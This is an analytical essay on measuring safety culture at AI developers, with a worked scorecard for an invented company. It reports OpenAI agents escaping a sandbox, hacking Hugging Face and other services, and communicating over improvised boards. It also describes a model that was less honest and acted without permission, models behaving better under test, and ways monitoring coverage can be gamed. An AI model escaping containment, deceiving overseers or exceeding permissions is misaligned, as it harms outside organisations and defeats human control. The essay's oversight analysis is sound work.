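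At least three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let staff who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously, and to tell them each month what has happened to their report. These updates resemble the feedback that nuclear plants give workers who report a fault.

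A reporting deadline does little if the company is slow to notice the incident, and a company that never looks for incidents can meet every deadline. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model looking for figures on public drug spending got into an Australian government health portal without permission. OpenAI found out 54 days later, on 11 August, when it reviewed its models' past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September, as Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports. The EU Code's five-day limit for breaches, if it had applied, would have shortened only the second delay, because it starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

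### What public ratings can see

The best-known public rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades for each area, and then averaged the areas. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0:

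| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The experts worked mostly from published documents. The institute acknowledges that it can't check companies' claims, and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. One indicator covers whether employees feel able to report dangers, but its evidence comes from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third parties rather than a staff survey. That evidence can still reveal an obvious contradiction between a company's policy and its conduct. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

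Some of the other indicators measure cooperation or opinions more than safety. Companies gain credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire, which five of the nine did, and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could oppose such a ban and still run its laboratory carefully. xAI didn't answer the questionnaire this time, and its grade fell from D to F. Not answering may explain part of the fall, because xAI lost that credit and the experts had less evidence to assess.

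Small gaps between companies' scores may not mean much. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. If four experts graded each area, and their grades for the same company had a standard deviation of 0.7, the choice of experts could account for a gap of up to about 0.4 between two overall scores. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is only 0.27. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to explain this way.

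Using evidence collected up to 3 June, the index's experts gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment, partly because it tested its models for more dangers than its competitors did. In July, OpenAI's models escaped during one of these tests. The score was defensible, since OpenAI may well have tested more thoroughly than anyone else. But testing whether a model can hack is itself hazardous, and the score did not cover whether the company could do it safely.

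SaferAI, a research nonprofit, has a narrower focus than the index. It grades companies' published safety frameworks, and the index uses its list of indicators. AI Lab Watch tracked a wider range of practices than SaferAI, but its author last updated it in September 2025. Both also depend largely on what companies make public.

### What developers write about themselves

A safety framework is a developer's own account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI has had one, the Preparedness Framework, for several years. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

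The Future of Life Institute's experts found that companies' frameworks had become more detailed but often lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

Writing a framework is also getting easier. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which follows the EU Code and includes a part on healthy risk culture. A template like this helps a small company that doesn't know where to start, but it also means that a company's well-written page on culture is no evidence that its culture is good.

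### OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models worked as agents, meaning they took actions such as running code. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards and put the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared systems, reached the internet and got into other organisations' computers. The main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services.

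Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and announced this on 21 July. It later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

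There had been earlier warnings too. In September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). The company said it had seen signs before July of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and that it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already published. This looks like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, although warnings can always be found after an accident, and outsiders don't know how many similar signals turned out to be harmless.

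OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, which few companies do so soon after an accident. Investigators from METR (2026) planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. They returned twice at OpenAI's invitation, once to ask how the company had compiled the data it gave them and once because the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of records. Its cooperation counts in its favour, but the investigators could correct the problem only because they had noticed that data were missing.

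### Two pauses and a stop button

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists what the company changed. It isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

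The new controls failed in part on 20 September. A model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the 30-minute rule applied, the run lasted about two hours too long.

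OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days. The pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Mediafax reports that the company then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that its monitoring had rated some of them less severely than it should have. Reviewers sometimes judged that an attempt had failed because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though it had contacted a service outside the sandbox. Dillon and Tinsley's participants made the same mistake when they rated a manager highly after a lucky escape.

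In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds, without relying on the job to obey an instruction to stop. If Control Room itself breaks down, every job loses access (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). This is a much stronger corrective action than a reminder to staff would have been.

The 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay, however:

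time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

If staff in September had taken the full 30 minutes to decide and then used Control Room, the model would have had access for about 46 minutes (15 + 30 + 0.6). Almost all of the improvement on the actual figure would have come from deciding sooner. A company that reports only its halting time therefore leaves out the parts that matter most. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has also not published independent tests of Control Room, how often it has stopped a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

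Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal activity. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company also replayed records of the July incident and found that the new system would have raised the alarm well before the agents reached Hugging Face. The learning loop requires this kind of check, and companies often skip it. But the replay shows only that the system can catch an incident its designers had already studied.

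### Did OpenAI learn?

The three incidents for which dates are public suggest that OpenAI got faster at noticing:

| Incident | When OpenAI noticed | When it told others |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June: Australian health portal | 11 August | 10 September |
| July: Hugging Face | 19 July, three days after the victim disclosed the attack | 21 July |
| 20 September: public chatbot | About 15 minutes later | Within six days |

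Three incidents can't establish a trend, especially as they happened in different settings and OpenAI can only date the incidents it has found. It is still reviewing past activity and has notified dozens of organisations. The review will probably find more old cases, which should be taken as a sign that the company is looking for them rather than that its models are getting worse.

Most of the repairs were single-loop learning, because they dealt with whatever had just failed. After July, OpenAI improved isolation and monitoring. In September the monitoring worked but the stop mechanism failed, so OpenAI built a better one. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July had proved insufficient.

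Other changes mattered more because they affected how fast the company moves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. OpenAI has also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. A cancelled release is better evidence of a company's priorities than any statement about culture, because it costs money.

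OpenAI now also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The case for the September run rested on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but because someone had written it down, staff could see which part of the argument had failed and that other runs might share the weakness. A board will learn very little from the share of jobs with an approved case, since no job should start without one. The number of cases reviewers rejected and the number of assumptions that later turned out to be wrong would be more useful.

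### Anthropic's pause commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Its main reason was that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the less careful ones may lead the field, and the world may be no safer.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were not persuaded. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges, and said this "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks generally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop together under terms that everyone can verify. Neither company has defined what would start or end such a pause.

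Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive against a long pause, which could make a company lose its place in the industry, but less so against short ones. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in two months without waiting for anyone, and remained one of the leading developers. The larger problem for measurement is that a threshold loses most of its value if a company can change it when it is close to being reached. NASA's engineers also had a reason each time they revised how much seal damage was acceptable. Anthropic could reduce this concern by continuing to report whether it would have had to pause under the old rule.

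### The case for borrowing from older industries

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI developers could cause a disaster by accident, even without malice or competition, and should learn from high-reliability organisations. Their recommendations included a questioning attitude among staff, outside scrutiny and several independent layers of defence. None of these requires a theory of how AI models work, since an engineer's fear of reporting a fault is a problem at an AI laboratory just as it is at a reactor.

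Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose in *Affirmative safety* that developers should have to show regulators that risks are below set limits before they build or release a dangerous system. Developers would have to provide evidence about their safety culture, information security and emergency plans, as well as tests of their models. The paper suggests an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons.

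No accident record could show that a risk is below a limit of 1 in 100,000. If the limit applied per year, the rule for periods without accidents (r = 3 / n) would require 300,000 accident-free years. A developer would have to argue from the condition of its controls and the quality of its organisation. This makes evidence about culture more important, but nobody knows how to convert a survey score into a probability. Regulators could refuse approval because of a poor culture, but they couldn't use a good one to show that the risk was below the limit.

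The software industry already has a practice that resembles a safety threshold. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points to site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, in which managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. For example, a service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up this "error budget", engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Managers can usually overrule them, but well-run companies deliberately make this awkward. The paper concludes that AI isn't so exceptional that developers have to invent safety from scratch.

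### Where AI developers differ

AI developers are still discovering what can go wrong, whereas the hazards in the chemical industry are better understood. HSE's method for choosing indicators starts with a list of possible accidents, which a chemical company can draw up from decades of fires and leaks. In July, OpenAI reported that a model designed to work for long periods had failed during internal use in ways that its tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. This was a sensible response, but the earlier test results had given too much reassurance.

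Unlike a tank under inspection, an AI model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI advises developers to track how often this happens and to block further work if the frequency reaches a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The technology changes faster than most measures of safety can track. GPT-6.1 Astra was due out less than a month after its predecessor. An annual survey would span several generations of models, and a control chart needs a long stable period to establish what is normal. Staff and managers change more slowly than models, so a climate survey stays current longer than a test of one model.

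Developers also have few agreed procedures, which makes compliance harder to define than when a manual says that technicians must test each alarm twice a year. OpenAI says that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI also describes its safety cases as something to aspire to, and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could play the role for AI that INPO plays for nuclear power, but it would share INPO's weakness of answering to the companies it is supposed to oversee.

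Commercial pressure is the most familiar of these problems. In April 2025, OpenAI was reportedly giving testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). Texas City and Transocean were also under commercial pressure, in their case to cut costs, and Kroll and colleagues describe a similar rush in the Soviet nuclear programme before Chernobyl. Racing is a good reason to measure whether safety work gets enough time, and it doesn't rule out using older methods.

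### The danger of copying the forms

Kroll and colleagues worry more that developers will adopt the appearance of safety management without the substance, which they call symbolic compliance. A company can fill in every document, appoint an official critic and commission an audit, then release the model regardless. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect because the rest of the group knew the disagreement was part of a procedure. Like Silbey, they reject the idea that anyone can simply install a culture.

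They also warn that a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe. A model may pass every test and still cause harm because of the tools, permissions and people around it. They focus on harm from AI systems in use today and reject speculation about future disasters caused by AI itself. The Future of Life Institute and Wasil and colleagues take such disasters seriously, but the warning about paperwork applies whichever view is right.

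They object to using these tools as rituals, not to the tools themselves. For each tool, an assessor can ask what the company did differently because of the result. OpenAI's safety reviews have passed this test at least once, when the company didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. A staff survey would pass if managers could name a decision it had changed.

### Which tools carry over

The methods that transfer best are those that don't depend on knowing in advance what will go wrong:

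| Tool | Needs stable, known hazards? | Use at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff climate surveys | No | Usable now, with questions about AI risks and release pressure |
| Confidential reporting and just culture | No | Usable now |
| Tracking whether fixes work | No | Usable now, with a new check for each new model |
| Outside assessors | Mostly no | Usable if they get enough access and technical expertise |
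| Indicators for critical controls | Partly | Usable for containment, monitoring and halting |
| Compliance audits | Partly | Limited until there are agreed procedures |
| Control charts and alert levels | Yes | Only for frequent events measured in the same way for months |
| Accident rates | Yes | Not usable for catastrophes |
| Validating scores against accidents | Yes, and many sites | Not feasible with so few companies |

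Critical controls carry over in part. Nobody at OpenAI foresaw the exact route the model would take in September, but they already knew that the sandbox had to hold, that someone had to notice if it didn't, and that staff had to be able to stop the run. A developer can test all of these without a complete list of what its models might attempt. But a sandbox that held one model may not hold a more capable one, so a passed test goes out of date when the next model arrives. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually try to break out. This keeps the result current, but a pass shows only that those models failed to escape.

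Validating grades against later incidents is the least likely to work. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies, so a correlation between the two would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. The companies also differ in how hard they look for incidents and how much they disclose. OpenAI disclosed more failures in 2026 after it extended its monitoring and began searching old records, so a simple count would make it look worse than a competitor that had done neither.

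## A worked scorecard for an AI developer

Larkfield is an invented company that trains frontier models and has 600 staff. Its scorecard covers one quarter. All results and thresholds are illustrative, and a real developer would have to choose its own thresholds before seeing any results.

The scorecard uses HSE's dual assurance approach, which gives each critical control a leading and a lagging indicator. The five controls are dangerous-capability testing, monitoring of AI agents and training runs, the ability to halt a job, protection of model weights, and channels for staff concerns. Developers' policies support most of these choices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Eleven promised to protect their models' weights, nine set out when they would hold back a release, and eight set out when they would halt development.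 The nine elements METR compared did not include monitoring a developer's own agents, but OpenAI's July incident justifies adding it.

### Choosing the indicators

Testing should show what harm a model could do before staff or the public use it. Larkfield tracks how many required tests its staff finish before a model moves to the next stage. Finished tests can still miss capabilities, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats what a model can do in a one-time test as a lower bound on its abilities. Larkfield's lagging indicator is therefore the number of models in use found to have a dangerous capability that the tests missed.

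Monitoring should alert someone to a dangerous act in time to stop it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Larkfield uses the same limit and counts how many attempts to cross a security boundary its monitoring missed or flagged late. It includes failed attempts, which give it more events to learn from. thezvi argues that an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for strategic reasons.

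Halting should stop a job before the model does serious harm. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for the decision, and OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds for the halt itself. Larkfield allows an hour from the forbidden act to the model's last output, and checks this with unannounced drills. In July, OpenAI's agents took about a day to get from leaked Hugging Face credentials to running commands on its servers, so an hour would have been fast enough, but it may not be for later models. The drill also has to check what the model leaves behind. CIOL notes that the research process can keep running after Control Room cuts off the model's output, and so could a program the model started on another computer.

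Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI protects its unreleased weights with encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. After the July incident, it also reduced standing privileges, the access rights that people hold all the time. Larkfield counts how often someone accessed weights without a second person's approval, and checks how many people with standing access use it.

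Staff concerns have to reach someone who can act on them. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its tests, and by 8 July agents had made a new board. Larkfield therefore counts the incident reviews that find a warning someone had seen but the safety team had never heard about. Its leading indicator is the share of concerns answered within a month, the interval that California's law sets for updates.

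### The quarter's results

| Control | Indicator | Result | Threshold | Action when crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Lagging: models in use with a dangerous capability that tests missed | 1 of 5 | Any | Head of safety suspends access that day; testing team adds a test within two weeks |
| | Leading: required tests finished before a model's next stage | 48 of 48 | Below 100% | Head of safety holds the model back |
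| Monitoring | Lagging: attempts missed, or flagged after 30 minutes | 2 of 14 | Any | Head of monitoring fixes the gap within two weeks and replays the attempt |
| | Leading: jobs monitored in the worst-covered class | 0 of 240 | Below 98% | Head of safety suspends that class of job the same day |
| Halting | Lagging: emergencies in which the job ran for over an hour | 0 of 3 | Any | Head of research pauses similar jobs |
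| | Leading: drills that ended within an hour | 11 of 12 | Below 100% | Head of safety suspends that class of job until a repeat drill passes |
| Weights | Lagging: accesses without a second approval | 0 of 1,184 | Any | Head of security blocks the account at once and investigates |
| | Leading: people with standing access who used it | 41 of 64 | Below 90% | Head of security removes unused access within five days |
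| Concerns | Lagging: incident reviews that found an unheard warning | 1 of 3 | Any | Chief executive explains the failure to the board within a month |
| | Leading: concerns answered within a month | 20 of 20 | Below 100% | Chief executive replies within a week |

Six of the ten results crossed their thresholds. For both testing and staff concerns, the leading indicator was perfect but the lagging one was not, so Larkfield has to improve the tests and the reporting channel, not just get people to use them more.

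Halting shows the opposite pattern. Staff stopped the job in time in all three real emergencies, but took 95 minutes in one drill. The emergencies all happened in office hours, whereas the drill was on a Sunday night and the engineer on duty didn't know whether she was allowed to stop the job. In August OpenAI said it was introducing clearer rules on who can stop a run. The September run showed that staff were still confused, and an unannounced drill might have revealed this earlier.

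### Why 97% coverage is not enough

Larkfield's monitoring covered 97% of all jobs:

| Class of job | Jobs | Monitored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff using AI agents | 7,000 | 6,965 | 99.5% |
| Capability tests | 2,100 | 2,085 | 99.3% |
| Training on general tasks | 660 | 650 | 98.5% |
| Training on hacking tasks | 240 | 0 | 0% |
| **All jobs** | **10,000** | **9,700** | **97%** |

Most of the unmonitored jobs are ones in which models learn to hack. If a hacking run has a 1 in 100 chance of a dangerous act and any other job has a 1 in 10,000 chance, Larkfield should expect about 3.4 dangerous acts a quarter, 2.4 of them in the unmonitored hacking runs. Its monitoring would cover 97% of the jobs but miss about 71% of the dangerous acts.

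A hundredfold difference in risk is plausible. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test, and found that it did so over 100 times less often with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI's monitoring in July also left out the tests in which the incident happened, though it covered many frontier training runs and a large majority of staff's use of coding agents.

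The average also depends on what Larkfield counts. If a training run uses 1,000 chip-hours, a capability test 50 and a staff session 10, monitoring covered only 77% of the chip-hours. Neither average is a good basis for a decision, because Larkfield could raise both by monitoring the 60 jobs it missed in the other classes while the hacking runs stayed unmonitored.

An overall score would hide the problem even more. With monitoring counted as 97%, the five leading indicators average 91%, which most boards would find reassuring. Under Larkfield's non-offsetting rule, the head of safety has to suspend the hacking runs whatever the other results are. She needs the authority to do this without the head of research's agreement, because the suspension will delay his work.

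She also shouldn't have to wait for the quarterly report. HSE warns that audits can be too infrequent to detect rapid change, and an AI developer can create a new class of job in an afternoon. Larkfield should check coverage daily and use the scorecard to show the board how long each gap lasted.

### The staff survey

Larkfield asked its staff whether they could delay a release over a safety concern without harming their careers. Of its 600 staff, 420 responded (70%):

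| Group | Responses | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 140 | 77 (55%) |
| Product and sales | 170 | 146 (86%) |
| Security and safety | 72 | 46 (64%) |
| Operations | 32 | 24 (75%) |
| Red team | 6 | Withheld |
| **All staff** | **420** | **293 (70%)** |

The red team is six people who try to make the models misbehave. Larkfield doesn't publish results for groups with fewer than ten responses, but that doesn't keep the red team's answers private. The other four groups add up to 414 responses and 293 people who agreed, so anyone can subtract these from the company totals and find that nobody in the red team agreed.

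To prevent this, Larkfield should combine the red team with security and safety before it calculates any results. Of the 78 respondents in the combined group, 46 (59%) agreed. A minimum of ten also can't protect a group whose members all give the same answer, so Larkfield should report results above 90% or below 10% only as "over 90%" or "under 10%". The red team's unanimous answer is probably the most important in the survey, and this method hides it. An outside interviewer could speak to the team's members in confidence and report the problem without saying who raised it.

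Larkfield's threshold is 60% agreement in each published group. Research and the combined security group both fall below it, although agreement across the whole company is 70%. The chief executive must therefore bring in outside interviewers and tell staff within 30 days what will change.

### Three measures of the learning loop

| Measure | Result | Threshold | Action when crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
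| Longest time from the first sign of a problem to the responsible team hearing of it | 19 days | Over 7 days | Head of safety traces where the report stopped |
| Past fixes that still work on the newest model | 8 of 12 | Below 100% | Head of safety restricts the model until staff repair the fixes |
| Incident reviews in which the same control had failed within the past year | 1 of 3 | Any | An outside reviewer examines the earlier fix |

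The longest time is more useful here than the average, because one warning that goes unheard for weeks can matter more than 20 heard on the day they were raised.

Larkfield retests its fixes on each new model, because new models can behave differently. OpenAI, for example, found that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox, but a newer one often kept looking for a way out. Four of Larkfield's 12 fixes no longer work, although staff had correctly recorded all 12 as complete.

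### What zero serious incidents means

Larkfield had no serious incidents in the quarter. It counts an incident as serious if a model gets into an outside system without permission or does comparable harm. A higher threshold would make it easier to report zero. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Most developers could report zero incidents of that size every quarter, however badly they ran their safeguards.

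Zero incidents in 10,000 jobs is compatible with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, by the rule for events that haven't happened (r = 3 / n). At Larkfield's current pace, that would be 12 incidents a year. This assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. Nobody monitored the 240 hacking runs, so the absence of known incidents there is hardly evidence. Even with full monitoring, 240 clean runs could not rule out a risk of 1 in 80 per run. Larkfield can conclude only that serious incidents it could detect were rare in its ordinary jobs, with the models it used that quarter.

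### Which figure is easiest to game

The share of concerns answered within a month is the easiest measure to game, because a form letter counts as an answer. An outsider could detect this by reading a random sample of replies and asking the people who raised the concerns whether anything had changed. If all 20 people got replies but only two saw a change or got a convincing reason for not making one, the 100% score is weak evidence that the developer takes concerns seriously.

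Monitoring coverage is nearly as easy to manipulate, and the consequences could be worse. If Larkfield reclassified its hacking runs as experiments that don't require monitoring, coverage would rise from 97% to 99.4% without anyone reporting a false number. Teams have a reason to want this, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about a fifth to computing costs.

An outside assessor should therefore first check the list of jobs. She should compile her own list from the records of which jobs used the company's chips and compare it with the monitoring team's list. If the team's list is incomplete, the figures for monitoring, halting and incidents may all be wrong. Raj explains that each job needs an identifier from OpenAI's Control Room before a model will respond, so the register of identifiers is another source. That register is complete only if no job can reach a model by another route,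 so she should try to start a job without an identifier.

She should then pick a few jobs from every class and look for their monitoring records. If she instead picked 20 jobs at random from the whole list, she would have only a 38% chance of including a hacking run.

### Testing the scorecard with planted faults

Larkfield can test its scorecard by creating faults on purpose and checking whether the figures change. Someone outside the monitoring team could disconnect ten harmless jobs from monitoring. If reported coverage stays the same, the figure is wrong. Testers could also access a decoy set of weights without a second approval, or ask a volunteer to raise a realistic concern and track how far it gets.

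Estimating the detection rate precisely requires many planted faults. If 16 of 20 show up in the figures, the true rate could be from 58% to 92%. To show with 95% confidence that the scorecard misses fewer than 1 in 20, Larkfield would have to plant about 60 faults and detect them all.

Past incidents can supply some of the faults. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, and its new monitoring caught considerably more than before. OpenAI judged everything the new monitoring missed to be low-severity. But in one of the missed cases, the model had explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. Another reviewer might have rated that case as more severe, so people who didn't build the monitoring should grade what it misses.

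Wasil and colleagues describe a harder test, for tools that inspect a model's internal workings. Testers would prepare perhaps 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, and would train some of them to deceive without telling the developer how many. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings alone. A developer that failed could not count these tools as a control against deception.

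All these tests are limited to the faults people think to plant. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, but the agents got out through software flaws that nobody had known about.

Drills should also test whether managers act on the results. An outsider could list every threshold that Larkfield crossed in the past year and check whether the named person took the required action on time. If the head of safety suspended only two of five unmonitored classes of job, the threshold is mostly not enforced. Larkfield could also show executives invented results for a bad quarter just before a planned release and ask each of them separately what they would stop. If their answers differ, the rules aren't clear enough.

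### Comparing scores with later incidents

The strongest test would be whether bad scores are followed by more incidents. There are too few frontier developers to compare one overall score per company, but they could compare scores for each class of job instead. Nine companies with four classes each would give 36 observations a quarter, though these would be worth fewer than 36 independent ones because classes within a company share managers and software.

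Poor monitoring finds fewer incidents, so such a comparison could easily make it look safe. To avoid this, someone would have to examine a random sample of stored records from every class, including the unmonitored ones, using the same tools for all of them. Companies would need to keep those records even for jobs that seemed uneventful.

They would also have to share more than incident reports. OpenAI has begun to publish reports of misaligned behaviour sooner, sometimes before it has fully fixed the problem, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one case it found 27 summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions. That would be a high rate among 1,000 summaries and a very low one among a million. Each company would therefore need to supply:

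- the number of jobs and chip-hours in each class
- monitoring coverage and drill results at the time
- every attempt to cross a security boundary, including failed ones, graded on a common severity scale
- when the first sign appeared, when someone noticed it, and how.

Companies may not want competitors to know how much computing power they spend on each kind of training, or which weaknesses their models found. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could hold the raw data and publish only rates, much as NASA removes pilots' names from their reports. Because the companies would control that body, outside researchers should be able to check its calculations.

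Detecting a twofold difference between well-scored and badly scored jobs would require 68 serious attempts, provided that the two groups did about the same amount of work and the attempts were independent. If nine companies each recorded three attempts a quarter, they would reach that total in less than eight months. Each company should file its scores with the standards body at the end of every quarter, before anyone knows about the next quarter's incidents, so that nobody can revise a good score after an accident.
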